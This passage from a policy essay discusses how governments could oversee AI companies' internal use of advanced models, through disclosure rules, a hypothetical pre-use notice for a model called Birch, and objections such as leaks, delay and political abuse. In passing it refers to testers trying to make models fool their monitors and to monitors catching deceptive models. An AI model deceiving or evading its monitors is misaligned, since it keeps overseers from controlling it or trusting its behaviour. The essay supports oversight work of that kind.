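Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose how long their internal models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and whether testers have tried to make the model fool its monitors. Companies would also report scores on tests of AI research ability after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

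In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also calls for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

| Step | In force or enacted | Proposed, voluntary or abandoned |
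|---|---|---|
| Publication | Safety frameworks and release reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Public summaries of internal use, from Charnock and colleagues |
| Notification after the fact | Incident reports and summaries of internal use under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publishing those summaries, dropped from SB 53 |
| Notice beforehand | The EU's two-week rule, if the company knows early enough | The revoked US order of 2023; system cards before internal use, from Stix and colleagues |
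| Review with advice | No general duty for training or internal use | Audits under the White House accord; audits dropped from SB 53 |
| Review with power to stop | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | The Senate draft; the binding standards in ARI's letter |

The strongest powers in force concern models on sale, while American officials learn about internal use mostly after it has begun.

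### A notice for Birch

A notice about internal use could be short. Imagine a law under which Birch's makers must file one 14 days before Birch first works on Cedar. The deadlines and figures here are invented, but most of the contents come from the questions that Charnock and colleagues propose:

- **Abilities.** Birch is a new model, not a variant of Alder. The company gives its scores on two tests of AI research and explains where it is much stronger than anything on sale.
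- **Use.** Birch will write training code and run experiments, working for up to nine hours without human steering. A human expert will review 60% of its changes to Cedar's training software.
- **Safeguards.** The company describes its isolation and monitoring, how testers tried to defeat them, and which attempts succeeded.
- **Decision.** A named executive approved the use. A named engineer can stop it at any hour. The safety team's main objection appears in its own words.

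Three examiners at the agency read the notice, with help from an outside evaluator who already works at the company. They will probably start with the 40% of changes that no human expert will review. They have five days to ask questions and another five to give an opinion. If they are satisfied, Birch starts work on day 14.

If they aren't, the consequences depend on the law. On the fourth step, the company may go ahead once the executive has answered the objection in writing and sent both documents to the board. On the fifth, the agency can freeze Birch's work on Cedar for up to 30 days. It must give specific reasons, the company can appeal to a judge within five days, and the freeze ends unless the agency shows that the problem remains. In either case, the company can stop Birch at any time without asking anyone.

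The agency would publish a summary after 90 days, including how many notices it had received and how often it had objected. New York's new office can write rules, but it isn't clear that it has the authority to require a notice like this one. Requiring one would probably take a new law.

### Would telling the government do more harm than good?

Information given to governments could leak. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. Birch's notice contains no weights or training methods, and the company could replace exact figures with ranges. California already lets only staff with a specific need see its summaries. Spies would still have reason to target a collection of notices from every developer, so the agency should hold as little detail as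 it can and examine the rest on the company's premises.

Delay is easier to estimate. The company can file while Birch is finishing its training, so that the 14 days add little delay. Freezes would add more. If examiners wrongly objected to one model in ten and each freeze lasted the full 30 days, the average loss would be three days per model. A company with a new model every six weeks would lose about 26 days a year. That is close to the length of OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, and it would be reasonable if the examiners also stopped a few dangerous uses.

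It is less certain that governments could recognise a dangerous use. Trump has argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily, and governments do have few specialists. An office that usually prepares for earthquakes won't know without help whether a monitor can catch a deceptive model. It could still check that a notice arrived, that the notice included any objection from the safety team, and that the company later did what it promised. New York will charge large developers to cover its office's costs, which should help it hire people who can do more.

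The most serious objection to giving governments the power to stop training is that they could misuse it for political ends. A president could freeze the work of a company that had criticised the government and approve the work of a friend's company. In June, officials were already deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, after the White House meeting, Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. The short time limits and the judge in Birch's case would make abuse harder, and examiners with fixed terms would be harder to pressure.

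The opposite danger is that the government wants the model too. SB 53 doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the military were waiting for Cedar, the officials best placed to question Birch's role might also be asking the company to hurry.

Examiners could also come to side with the companies, as some of the FAA's managers did with Boeing. Sharing reports with a second agency takes little effort and helps protect against this, since a company would have to win over two offices instead of one. New York's office can share both incident reports and summaries of internal use with other agencies. California's law allows this for incident reports but doesn't mention sharing the summaries.

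Foreign competition is a reason to be careful about a freeze, the fifth step, but a weak argument against requiring a notice, the third. A notice takes a few people a few days to write and doesn't stop any work. A freeze could reduce an American company's lead over China, and officials should weigh that before imposing one. They could hardly do so without a notice, because they wouldn't know how far ahead the company was, how it was using its best model, or how well it had protected the weights from theft. If the US government ever wants China to accept limits on AI-driven research, it will also need some way to show that American companies are following them.
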